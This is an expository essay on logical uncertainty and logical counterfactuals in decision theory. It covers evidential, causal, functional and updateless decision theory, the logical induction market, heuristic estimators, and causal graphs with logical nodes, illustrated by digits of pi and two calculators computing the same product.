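# Logical counterfactuals and decision theory: how to reason about the outputs of deterministic computations

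## Why a fixed output can be uncertain, and why an agent needs to ask "what if"

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. A person can understand every line of a computer program and still not know its output. For example, a short program might compute the 87,653rd digit of π and return 0 if the digit is even and 1 if it is odd. It will return the same number on every machine that runs it correctly, but hardly anyone could say which. A logical counterfactual is a conditional about what would be true if such a program had returned the other number. Decision theorists study logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals together because an agent may itself be a program. Such an agent will perform only one act, but to choose well it has to compare that act with acts it will never perform.

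The example of the digit of π comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows what the computer does may be uncertain of its output because she doesn't know the input, which might depend on a coin toss she did not see. This is empirical uncertainty. She can resolve it only by looking, and Bayes' theorem gives a good account of how to learn from observation. She may also know both the input and the procedure but lack the time to work out the result. This is logical uncertainty, as with the digit of π, and she can resolve it by thinking alone. Most practical reasoning involves both kinds.

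*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) distinguishes algorithms from computations. An algorithm is a template that still needs inputs, such as "multiply" or "multiply by 987". A computation is an algorithm with all its inputs supplied, such as 678 × 987, and it has a single output. Using "algorithm" to mean "computation" invites paradox, because an algorithm can give different outputs for different inputs.

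### Odds on a settled fact

A probability can describe a person's ignorance of a fixed fact, such as whether 678 × 987 equals 669,186. Some statisticians object that this probability makes no sense, because the equation is either true or false and nothing about it is random. Yudkowsky answers that the same could be said of a die roll that somebody has written down and sealed in an envelope, or of a draw from a tumbling barrel of 30 red balls and 10 white ones, since the tumbling may be deterministic. A person who gives red a probability of 75 per cent is describing her own ignorance of where the balls are.

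His stronger reply is a forced choice. Suppose a person has heard, on good authority, that the product is either 669,186 or 669,168, and has no time to multiply. She must choose between a gamble in which she dies if the product is 669,186 and one in which she dies unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. If she regards the two products as equally likely, her probability of dying is 1/2 in the first gamble and 15/16 in the second, so she should choose the first. The product is in fact 669,186, so she would die, but the choice was still sensible given what she knew. The argument shows that anyone who must act under logical uncertainty needs something that works like a probability. It does not show how to assign that probability when nobody has narrowed the answer to two candidates. Yudkowsky leaves that open, and remarks that "ask a human mathematician" will do for his purposes.

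### Logical omniscience

Ordinary probability theory does not let a reasoner be uncertain about the result of a calculation. Its axioms require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so it follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the axioms must therefore be at least as sure of B as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so she must give B a probability of zero.

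The theory thus describes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what she believes, an idealisation called logical omniscience. This does little harm in a problem about dice, where the deductions are easy and all the interesting uncertainty is about the world. Probabilities are coherent relative to a given set of logical relations if they obey the axioms wherever those relations hold. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that probabilities coherent relative to all of logic cannot represent uncertainty about what a computation returns, which is the uncertainty at issue here. Approximating such probabilities step by step does not help much, because the approximation may become reasonable about a computation only after somebody has run it.

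Philosophers of probability noticed the difficulty long before anyone connected it with programs that make decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues trace it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of a 1967 essay, takes up a complaint by the statistician L. J. Savage that the theory would require a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed applying the axiom about implication only once the reasoner has proved the implication. This removes the absurd demand but does not settle what probability the digit should have before the proof arrives. In philosophy of science, Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* connects the same idealisation, that reasoners are logically omniscient, to the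 puzzle of how a fact scientists have long known can support a new theory. Part of what scientists learn in such a case is that the theory entails the fact, which an omniscient reasoner would already know.

Interest in logical uncertainty revived among researchers thinking about agents. Much of their work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on the topic, stated that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty. A year later, Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI offered what they called a partial solution.

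### When the program is the agent

An agent needs more than a probability for each possible output. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pictures. He can imagine the possible presses and pick the one that scores best. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her action is a single fact about that world, so she has no function into which she could feed the other actions.

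A reasoner needs to decide what probability to give each possible output of a computation that nobody has run, or that someone has run but now doubts. The reasoner also needs to decide what to suppose when asking what would happen if the output were different.

The trouble with supposing shows up in a program of two lines:

```
if 7 × 8 is greater than 50, return Left
otherwise, return Right
```

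Suppose a second program reads the first program's result and pays it $1 for Left and $3 for Right. Nearly everyone would say that the first program does badly, because it would have earned $3 by returning Right. But 7 × 8 is 56, so arithmetic guarantees that it returns Left. If we suppose that it returns Right and keep everything else we know, we get a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. For example, if the program returns Right, then either it returns Right or the payment is a million dollars. We also know that it does not return Right, so the payment is a million dollars. The same argument shows that the payment is nothing. In classical logic, "if the program returns Right, the payment is $3" is true, but so is the same sentence with any other sum, so its truth doesn't tell us which act was better.

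A procedure that relies on such sentences can give bad advice. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a program that always returns Low, where the acts High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. A second procedure looks for the program's best act. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, searching for proofs of the form "if the program returns this act, the outcome is that one", and recommends the first act for which it finds a proof. If it tries Med before High, it finds a valid proof that Med leads to an outcome of 3, only because the program provably never returns Med. It therefore recommends Med, which is worth 2.

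A conditional whose "if" part is impossible is a *counterpossible*, and a logical counterfactual is a counterpossible about the output of a computation. The example shows that the "if … then" of classical logic is unsuitable for evaluating such conditionals. The established decision theories rely on two other tools.

### Seeing a wet pavement and wetting it

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. To find the probability of B given A, divide the probability that both hold by the probability that A holds:

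P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

A causal graph adds information about which variables cause which. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with an example in the framework of Judea Pearl's book *Causality*. Rain and a garden sprinkler can each make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is likely to be slippery. He puts the chance of rain on a summer day at 20 per cent and the chance that the sprinkler is on at 30 per cent. For simplicity, suppose that either one always wets the pavement and that nothing else does. The pavement is then dry only if there is no rain and the sprinkler is off, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so it is wet with probability 0.44.

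Someone who *sees* a wet pavement should raise her probability of rain from 20 per cent to 0.20 / 0.44, or about 45 per cent. If she *makes* the pavement wet with a bucket, she should leave it at 20 per cent, because pouring water doesn't cause rain. Pearl writes the second case as P(rain | do(wet)). To compute it, one erases the arrows into the node "wet", sets that node's value directly, and recomputes only what lies downstream, an operation called an *intervention*. Slipperiness is downstream, so it changes just as it would if rain had wet the pavement. Rain and the sprinkler are upstream, so their probabilities don't change.

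Anyone who has worked out that the two-line program returns Left gives Right a probability of zero, so the conditional probability of a $3 payment given Right is 0/0, which is undefined. An intervention avoids this problem. It sets the node for the program's act to Right, even if that act is improbable or impossible, and follows the arrow to the payment, which is $3.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

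Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news. An act's value is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities conditional on the act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. In Pearl's notation, the CDT formula is the same but with P(outcome | do(act)) in place of P(outcome | act).

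Conditionals and counterfactuals usually agree, but *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an example where they differ. A woman can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, the most likely explanation is that she had a good reason; perhaps a man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000 each. If the news makes us 90 per cent sure that there was such a buyer, then her expected payoff, conditional on her taking the $1, is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1 = $900.10, far more than $100. Yet if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100 on an ordinary day with no buyer, she would have been $99 poorer. The answers differ because the conditional treats her act as evidence about her circumstances, while the counterfactual changes the act and keeps the circumstances fixed.

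A defender of EDT can deny that the theory would send an agent after the $1. Once the agent has seen that there is no buyer, it conditions on that too, and its own act gives it no further evidence about whether there is one. Ellery Eells argued in 1984 that enough self-knowledge protects an evidential agent in most cases. This is a reasonable defence, but it has trouble with an agent that knows its own workings well enough to foresee its act, because the other act then has probability zero and conditioning on it means dividing by zero again. Leaving the agent slightly unsure of its act makes the calculation well defined, but the answer can still be wrong. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had struck it. For this agent the better act is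 evidence of damage, and if it learned that it had taken that act, it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

CDT avoids this problem because intervening on the act removes its link to the cosmic rays, but it has other difficulties. Soares and Fallenstein observe that the causal graph must contain a single node for "the agent's act", whereas an accurate description of a machine would contain a great many transistors and no such node. They also object that intervening on a physical act changes only that act and its effects, even when there is a second machine running the same computation. The agent then reasons about a situation in which one computation has two outputs.

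Two more recent theories start from that objection. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of its decision function that has the best consequences, counting its effects wherever anything computes or predicts that function. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the policy (a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation) that looks best from an earlier state of knowledge, and follows that policy whatever it learns. Even people close to the work did not see at first how much it owed to the older problem about probability. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's post on the forerunner of FDT, opens with Dai asking why Yudkowsky had not mentioned earlier that the theory "mainly had to do with logical uncertainty".

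An agent that varies the output of a computation, and not just its own bodily movement, has to evaluate a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares conceded in 2017 that nobody had a satisfactory account of how to do this, and called this gap the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They took some comfort from the fact that mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either that supposition or its opposite is presumably a contradiction. But mathematicians can do this while they don't know which of the two is the contradiction, and an agent that has already worked out its own output can no longer rely on such ignorance.

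## The probability of a distant digit of pi

Suppose a bookmaker sells a share that pays $1 if the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7 and nothing otherwise. No known method could compute that digit within the lifetime of the universe, so a buyer has to name a price without knowing the digit. Ten cents seems about right.

Logical omniscience rules this price out. A buyer whose prices are coherent with all of arithmetic must price a bet on the correct digit at $1 and bets on the other nine at $0, but the axioms do not help her find the correct digit.

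She still has good reasons to value a share at ten cents. Nothing she knows favours one digit over another, and the digits computed so far occur about equally often. The digit 7 occurs 99,800 times among the first million decimal digits of π. Someone who had bought a share in each of those digits at 10 cents would have spent $100,000 and received $99,800. A buyer at 12 cents would have lost $20,200, and a seller at 8 cents would have lost $19,800. Nobody has proved that the frequency of 7s tends to one in ten, so the price is based on the many digits already observed.

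Hacking placed Savage's complaint about the remote digit of π at the head of his essay. Savage ended the complaint by asking whether the theory could make "allowance within it for the cost of thinking" or whether that would "entail paradox." A small calculation illustrates such an allowance. Suppose a computer could find a nearer digit for a fee, and the bookmaker charges 5 cents for the share, which pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A buyer who gives a 7 a probability of 0.10 expects to gain 5 cents by buying at once. If she computes the digit first, she will buy only if it is a 7, which gives her 95 cents one time in ten, or 9.5 cents on average. The computation is therefore worth 4.5 cents to her, and she should pay no more than that. This calculation isn't available to a logically omniscient buyer, who would already know the digit. Savage's worry about paradox remains, because working out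 whether a calculation is worth its fee is itself a calculation that costs something.

Hacking replied that this difficulty arises whenever a person has not noticed something that follows from what she knows, not only with π. His remedy is to waive the axiom about implication until she has proved the implication. This lets the buyer keep her ten cents, but she now needs another test of whether her prices make sense.

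### A sure loss

Suppose she prices "the digit is 7" at 0.10 and "the digit is odd" at 0.05. A bettor can sell her one share of the first claim for 10 cents and buy one share of the second from her for 5 cents. He starts 5 cents ahead. What happens next depends on the digit:

| Digit | He pays her | She pays him | His total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1 | $1 | $0.05 |
| 1, 3, 5 or 9 | $0 | $1 | $1.05 |
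| 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |

She loses at least 5 cents whatever the digit is. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The bettor needed to know only that 7 is odd. She knows this too, so her own knowledge is enough to show that her two prices conflict.

A bettor who had computed the digit could also profit from her price of 0.10. He could sell her a share if the digit was not a 7, gaining 10 cents, or buy one if it was, gaining 90 cents. But he wins because he has done a computation that she has not, and it seems harsh to call her irrational for that. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the use of Dutch books in support of the probability axioms to Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937. The traditional argument puts no limit on what the bettor can compute, so it treats this loss the same as the earlier one.

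### How much logic should prices respect?

A good standard for assigning probabilities to arithmetical claims should allow 0.10 for "the digit is 7" but forbid combining it with 0.05 for "the digit is odd", since 7 is odd. Requiring coherence with all arithmetical truths forbids the 0.10 as well. So does requiring coherence only with what Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers, can prove, because PA can prove what any given digit of π is, even if the proof is far too long to write down.

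Garber went much further in 1983 and required only coherence with propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". He treated "the digit is 7" as an unanalysed atom, so propositional logic allows it to have a probability of 0.10. He also added atoms of the form "A entails B" and required anyone certain of both A and "A entails B" to be certain of B. The buyer can then give probability 0.10 to "the rules of arithmetic entail that the digit is 7", and if a trustworthy computer later reports this entailment, she learns it by ordinary conditioning.

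Garber proposed this weaker standard to explain how long-known facts can support a new theory, and his approach to that puzzle remains controversial. Colin Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that solutions of this kind have serious internal difficulties and that a straightforward classical Bayesian solution exists. That dispute does not settle whether the standard suits the bet on π, where it has two other problems. First, "the digit is odd" is another unanalysed atom, so propositional logic alone allows the buyer to give probability 0.10 to the digit being 7 and 0.05 to its being odd. She has to add the link between 7 and oddness herself. Second, full coherence with propositional logic is still very demanding. A truth table for 300 atoms has 2^300 rows, more than there are atoms in the visible universe, and no known method checks such formulas quickly in every case.

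Haim Gaifman, in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), restricted the set of sentences instead. A reasoner's probabilities have to respect only those deductions whose every step lies inside some limited collection of sentences. Suppose the buyer's collection contains "the digit is 7", "the digit is odd" and "if the digit is 7, it is odd". She must then price "the digit is odd" at 0.10 or more. She need not price "the digit is 7" at 0 or 1, because computing the digit would involve an enormous number of sentences outside the collection. Both results are correct. The approach also partly accounts for the effort of thinking, since a reasoner can enlarge her collection by doing more work. But the answer depends on which sentences she happened to include. Gaifman's standard ignores even simple tautologies outside the collection, so in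 that respect it is weaker than Garber's.

The remaining approach keeps the logic unchanged but limits the bettor's computational resources. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) models fair bets on unproven statements and considers arbitrage by traders with such limits. He connects the model with the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous proofs", which would establish a theorem with high probability instead of certainty, and comments that these probabilities would be inherently subjective.

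A limited bettor is hard to define when there is only one bet. For any particular digit, some very short program prints the correct answer at once because the digit is stored in it, even if no one knows which program it is. That program can beat any price strictly between 0 and 1. The requirement that no fast program can beat the price therefore makes sense only for an endless series of bets, where no finite list of stored answers is enough to keep winning forever.

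### Logical induction as a market

Garrabrant and colleagues build their theory of logical induction on such a series. They imagine a market that sets a daily price for each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of PA. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and traders can buy or sell shares at the market price. The price of a sentence on day n is the reasoner's probability for it on that day.

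A second program, the deductive process, prints a list of theorems. The list is finite on any given day, but it only grows, and every theorem of PA eventually appears on it. This program is slow, and the aim is to have good prices long before it prints the answer.

The market has many traders, each a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. It can use all the prices so far, including the current day's. It must compute its orders for day n in polynomial time, meaning at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n³. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. For example, a trader may buy gradually less as a price rises, but it may not buy a whole share at 0.50 and sell a whole share at any higher price.

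Each way of labelling sentences true or false puts a value on a trader's shares. A labelling is open on a given day if it does not conflict, by propositional logic, with the theorems printed so far. The trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all labellings open on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound, so that it risks a limited sum and can make an unlimited profit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

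The bettor from the Dutch book would also profit from bad prices in a logical market. Suppose that on each day n the market prices claims about the digit of π at position 2^n, and that it always prices "this digit is 7" at 0.10 and "this digit is odd" at 0.05. As before, the bettor sells the first claim and buys the second. Until the deductive process prints the theorem that this digit is odd if it is a 7, there is an open labelling in which the digit is a 7 and not odd, and in that labelling he is down 95 cents. He therefore waits for the theorem before making another pair of trades, so he never risks more than 95 cents, and he gains at least 5 cents each time. A market that made this mistake forever would not be a logical inductor.

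It is not obvious that any computable prices could satisfy the criterion, since there are infinitely many traders and each can react to the prices. The construction has three stages.

The construction first makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each copy behaves like the original until its orders could push its losses past its budget in some labelling not yet ruled out, and then the construction reduces those orders.

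Next, it combines all these copies into one giant trader, with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total possible loss finite. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a budget large enough never to bind, so the giant trader would exploit the market too. Preventing the giant trader from exploiting the market is therefore enough to stop every trader from doing so.

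The last stage sets the prices, and here continuity matters. Picture a day with one sentence for sale, "this digit is 7", and two traders. When the price is p, one of them buys 1 − 10p shares, where a negative number means selling. The other buys half a share at any price. Their combined demand is

1.5 − 10p

which is zero at p = 0.15. At that price the first trader sells half a share and the second buys it, so together they gain nothing whatever the digit turns out to be. If one digit in ten is a 7, the second trader loses 2.5 cents on each purchase on average. With a budget of $1 it can make only 13 full purchases at 7.5 cents before it has to wait for the deductive process to settle some of them, and its losses eventually use the money up. Without it, demand is 1 − 10p and the price returns to 0.10.

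With many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a suitable set of prices. The theorem applies to a rule that raises the price of whatever the giant trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. This rule is continuous, so it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, any sentence the giant trader would still buy already costs $1, and any it would still sell is already priced at $0, so neither trade can make a profit. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the giant trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n. Its total gains therefore never exceed $1, so neither it nor any trader inside it exploits the market.

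### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this criterion, usually by describing a trader who would profit if the property failed. For instance, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving below 0.40 and back above 0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents a cycle without ever holding more than one share. The limiting prices are also coherent relative to PA: theorems have a limit of 1, refutable sentences have a limit of 0, and a sentence never ends up more probable than one it implies.

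Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee on its own. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner with this property might be certain both that a program returns 0 and that it returns 1, until it ran the program. Their theorem about learning ahead of proof rules out such behaviour in the long run. It applies to any list of theorems, one for each day, that a program can write down in polynomial time, even if the program cannot prove them. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the deductive process will not print that theorem until much later. If the prices kept dipping below 0.99, a trader could buy one share at each dip and hold it until the theorem appeared, gaining at least a cent each time.

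The statements "if the digit at position 2^n is a 7, it is odd" form a list of this kind, so their prices approach 1 long before anyone has computed the digits. A related theorem about lists of mutually exclusive possibilities implies that the prices of the ten statements from "this digit is 0" to "this digit is 9" approach a total of 1.

Another theorem gives the price of ten cents. A series of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency 0.10 if one in ten is true and no efficient method of choosing days, even one that uses the market's prices, selects a series of days on which the proportion differs. For such a series, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.10. If the price were above 0.12 on infinitely many days, a trader could sell a little on each of them, gaining at least 2 cents per share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit.

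The positions here are 2^n rather than n because this result needs digits that are hard to compute in the time available. Known methods find the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so a trader could compute that digit on day n, bet on it, and bankrupt a market that kept charging 10 cents. No known method finds the digit at position 2^n that quickly. The theorem also requires these digits to be pseudorandom, which nobody has proved.

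Write P_n for the prices on day n and S_k for the sentence "the digit at position 2^k is a 7". The market then has two kinds of long-run behaviour:

- for a fixed digit k, P_n(S_k) tends to 0 or to 1 as n grows
- for the current day's digit, P_n(S_n) tends to 0.10 as n grows, if the digits are pseudorandom

The classical axioms require the first answer, but the market reaches it only after the deductive process has determined the digit. Until the digit can be computed, a sensible buyer gives the second answer. A logical inductor can give each answer at a different time because its probabilities change as it computes, even when it observes nothing new about the world.

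### No deadline

These theorems are all about the long run, and none guarantees a good price on any particular day. If someone changes a logical inductor's prices in any way for the first billion days only, the result is still a logical inductor. The 10^100th digit of π lies between the digits that the market considers on days 332 and 333, since 2^332 is a little less than 10^100. The theory doesn't imply that the price on those days will be near 0.10. Two logical inductors can disagree completely about the digit, which supports MacFie's remark about subjectivity.

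The algorithm also requires an enormous amount of computation. It checks its traders' budgets against every labelling not yet ruled out, and the number of labellings can double with each new sentence. It finds its prices by brute-force search. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as theoretically interesting but impractical. They add that it does not decide what to think about. It can therefore price the digit but not determine whether computing it is worth the effort, so it does not answer Savage's question either.

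*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, June 2026) helps to explain why a deadline is so hard to obtain. It starts from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a logic of inductive reasoning. The logic's language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. The paper examines whether a logic can meet both conditions if its language includes arithmetic.

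They begin with a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. If a formula did define them, "has probability 1" would pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula can do that.

Mercier and colleagues trace the problem to the Gaifman condition, the assumption that the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Together with certainty in the theorems of PA, this condition implies that every true sentence has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0.

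They then drop the condition and require only that the theorems of PA have probability 1 and that probabilities add up for sentences that PA proves incompatible. Such probabilities exist, and a program can approach them in the limit. For each sentence, it produces estimates that eventually settle down, without indicating when they have settled. But no program can compute the probabilities to a chosen accuracy. If one could, we could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and keep either each sentence or its negation, making sure that everything kept so far had a positive joint probability. This would yield a computable, complete and consistent extension of PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies does not exist. The proof also rules out a program that gives only ever-improving lower bounds on the probabilities, and one that gives only ever-improving upper bounds.

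Mercier and colleagues do not discuss logical inductors, but their result has a fairly direct bearing on them. It does not threaten the prices on any given day. Those are computable, and they escape the theorem because on any given day the market has not yet put every theorem of PA at 1. The limit of the prices is another matter. It satisfies both of the weaker requirements, so it is one of the probability functions that a program can approach but not compute. It follows that no program can take an arbitrary sentence and say by what day its price will be within, say, 0.01 of the limit for good. If one could, it would make the limit computable. The lack of a general deadline is therefore not a weakness of one algorithm that a cleverer one might avoid. Any computable sequence of prices with a limit coherent relative to PA has it. (The digits of π are an easy case in this respect, because there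 is always a known, if enormous, number of steps after which the answer is available.)

The limit must also violate the Gaifman condition. For example, "PA is consistent" means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from PA. If PA is consistent, it can prove this for each number separately, but by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove the general claim. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their limit gives probability 1 only to what the axioms prove. In the limit, a logical inductor over PA therefore gives probability 1 to every instance but less than 1 to the general claim.

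Mercier and colleagues are not impressed by probabilities that a program reaches only in the limit. They note that statisticians also rely on long-run results, but usually with some guarantee about how fast the error shrinks, and here there is none. That criticism applies to logical inductors as well, although they learn many patterns long before the proofs arrive, which convergence alone does not ensure. Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that in some sense learns logically. A logical inductor does learn, but it is a computable sequence of probability functions rather than a single one.

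Once the deductive process has refuted "the digit is 7", the probability that a logical inductor assigns to that sentence tends to 0. A reasoner may still want to ask what else would have been true if the digit had been a 7. Answering with conditional probabilities means dividing by a number that tends to 0, and the logical induction criterion puts little constraint on the result. This limits the use of conditional probability for logical counterfactuals, and the problem becomes serious when the refuted sentence is about the reasoner's own act.

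### Presuming independence

A mathematician can assign a probability of 0.10 to a distant digit being a 7 without simulating a stock market. For the probability that two distant digits are both 7s, she multiplies 0.10 by 0.10 to get 0.01, since she knows of no connection between them. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu examine this habit and look for a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It would treat quantities as independent by default and revise its guess when given an argument that they are connected.

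Prime numbers show how such estimates are revised. The proportion of primes among whole numbers near n is about 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million this is about 0.072. If we assume independence, the chance that n and n + 2 are both prime is 0.072², or about 0.0052. But the two numbers are either both odd or both even. They are both odd half the time, where independence predicts a quarter, so we double the estimate to 0.0105. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Neither number is a multiple of 3 in 1/3 of cases, where independence predicts 4/9, so we multiply by 3/4 and get 0.0079. Correcting for all the remaining primes gives about 0.0069. Adding up such estimates gives roughly 8,248 pairs below a million, and the true number is 8,169. No one has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

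This method gives an estimate for a single quantity immediately, without a long series of similar bets. We can also see the reasons for the estimate, whereas the price in a logical inductor emerges from the trades of many programs. The method's weakness is that the estimate depends on which arguments we are given. If someone told us that the two numbers are both odd or both even, but did not mention multiples of 3 and larger primes, our estimate would be about 50 per cent too high. Adding an argument can also make the estimate less accurate. The estimate of 0.0052, which ignored all connections, was closer to the truth than the estimate of 0.0105, which included one.

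No one has found a general algorithm of this kind either. Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed properties that a good estimator should have, but left open whether any estimator has them all. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which the three wrote with Jacob Hilton and Andrea Lincoln, argues that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its arguments imply that its guess is too low, it should already have guessed higher. The paper reports that it is difficult to tell whether a given estimator meets precise versions of this requirement. It also considers requiring that the errors average out to zero over a range of problems, but this ran into obstacles in two test cases. For the digit of π, the presumption of independence and the logical induction market both give a probability of 1/10. Logical induction provably satisfies its criterion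 but gives no guarantee of when its prices become accurate, while heuristic estimation gives an immediate answer but still lacks a settled criterion.

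## Two calculators working on the same product

A reasoner who has assigned a probability to a computation's output can still make mistakes about the machines that run it. Yudkowsky shows this with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to compute 678 × 987. An observer has checked every part of both, so she knows that each will multiply correctly. As in the earlier choice between gambles, she knows only that the product is 669,186 or 669,168, and she thinks the two are equally likely.

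For either screen alone, she gives each number a probability of 1/2. For the two screens together, her probabilities should be:

| | Neptune shows 669,186 | Neptune shows 669,168 |
|---|---|---|
| Mongolia shows 669,186 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Mongolia shows 669,168 | 0 | 1/2 |

If she treated the screens like two tossed coins, she would multiply 1/2 by 1/2 and put 1/4 in every cell. She would then think the screens had a 1/2 chance of differing, and would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if they differ, even though that ticket never pays.

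### Screening off

An ordinary causal graph leads her to make this mistake. Suppose the same factory built both calculators. The graph has a node F for the factory, with arrows to C_M and C_N, the internal states of the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune. Arrows also run from C_M to the Mongolian screen, O_M, and from C_N to the Neptunian screen, O_N.

Before she opens the calculators, this graph connects the two screens, because the factory might have fitted both machines with a chip that adds instead of multiplying. If the Mongolian screen showed 1,665 (678 + 987), she would conclude that the factory had used the adding chip and would expect 1,665 on Neptune too.

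Opening the calculators breaks this connection. In a causal graph, the direct causes of a variable *screen off* its remoter causes: once she knows the direct causes, the remoter ones tell her nothing more about it. She already knows what is inside the Neptunian calculator, so neither the factory nor the Mongolian screen can tell her anything further about the screen on Neptune. The graph therefore implies that

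P(O_M, O_N | C_M, C_N) = P(O_M | C_M) × P(O_N | C_N)

which is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for every pair of numbers, including the impossible ones.

Perhaps the graph has left out some other physical link. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, tests this idea with two machines that have no factory in common. Mayan engineers multiply 758,439 by 990,452 with cords and pegs, while cartographers in Song dynasty China multiply the same numbers on an automated abacus. Altair adds a node c for any physical influence that the machines might share. With s₁ and s₂ for their states and o₁ and o₂ for their outputs, the probability of a full set of values is the sum, over all values of c, of

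P(o₁ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂) × P(s₁ | c) × P(s₂ | c) × P(c)

The first two factors do not depend on c, so they come outside the sum, and summing the product of the other three over c gives P(s₁, s₂). Dividing by P(s₁, s₂) leaves P(o₁ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂), so the outputs are again independent given s₁ and s₂. The same holds for any shared influence that acts through the machines' states, however far back it lies.

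The physical graph works for a logically omniscient observer. She would assign probability 1 to each calculator showing the correct number, so the probability that both show it is 1 × 1 = 1. The graph fails only for someone who knows everything about the calculators except what they will show.

She could also get the right table by drawing an arrow from one screen to the other. But that arrow would imply that a technician who rewired the display in Mongolia could change the number on Neptune, about four light-hours away.

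### A node for the product

Yudkowsky solves this by adding a node for the product itself. Altair calls this a *logical node* and defines it as a node for the graph builder's uncertainty about a particular logical fact. This node, L, has no parents and takes the values 669,186 and 669,168 with probability 1/2 each. Each screen now has two parents, L and the state of its own calculator. If the calculator multiplies correctly, its screen shows the value of L.

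To find the probability of a pair of numbers, she considers both values of L. For two screens showing 669,186, the calculation is

1/2 × 1 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 × 0 = 1/2

and for 669,186 in Mongolia with 669,168 on Neptune it is

1/2 × 1 × 0 + 1/2 × 0 × 1 = 0

The other two cells follow in the same way, which gives the correct table. Inspecting the calculators no longer makes the screens independent, because L is not part of either machine and she has not learned its value. When the Mongolian screen shows 669,186, she becomes certain of L and therefore of the screen on Neptune, hours before any signal could arrive from there. If two envelopes held copies of the same letter, she would learn just as quickly what was in the one on Neptune by opening the one in Mongolia.

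The physical nodes and the inputs still matter. If she had found an adding chip in the Neptunian calculator, its screen would show 1,665 whatever the value of L. If someone on Neptune had entered 988 instead of 987, that screen would depend on a different logical node.

### Why dice are different

Someone who has checked that two dice are fair gives a six a probability of 1/6 on each die and a double six a probability of 1/36. She is right to multiply because she learns nothing about one die by reading the other. She does not know the speed or angle of either throw, and these vary between throws. With the calculators, she already knows all the physical facts.

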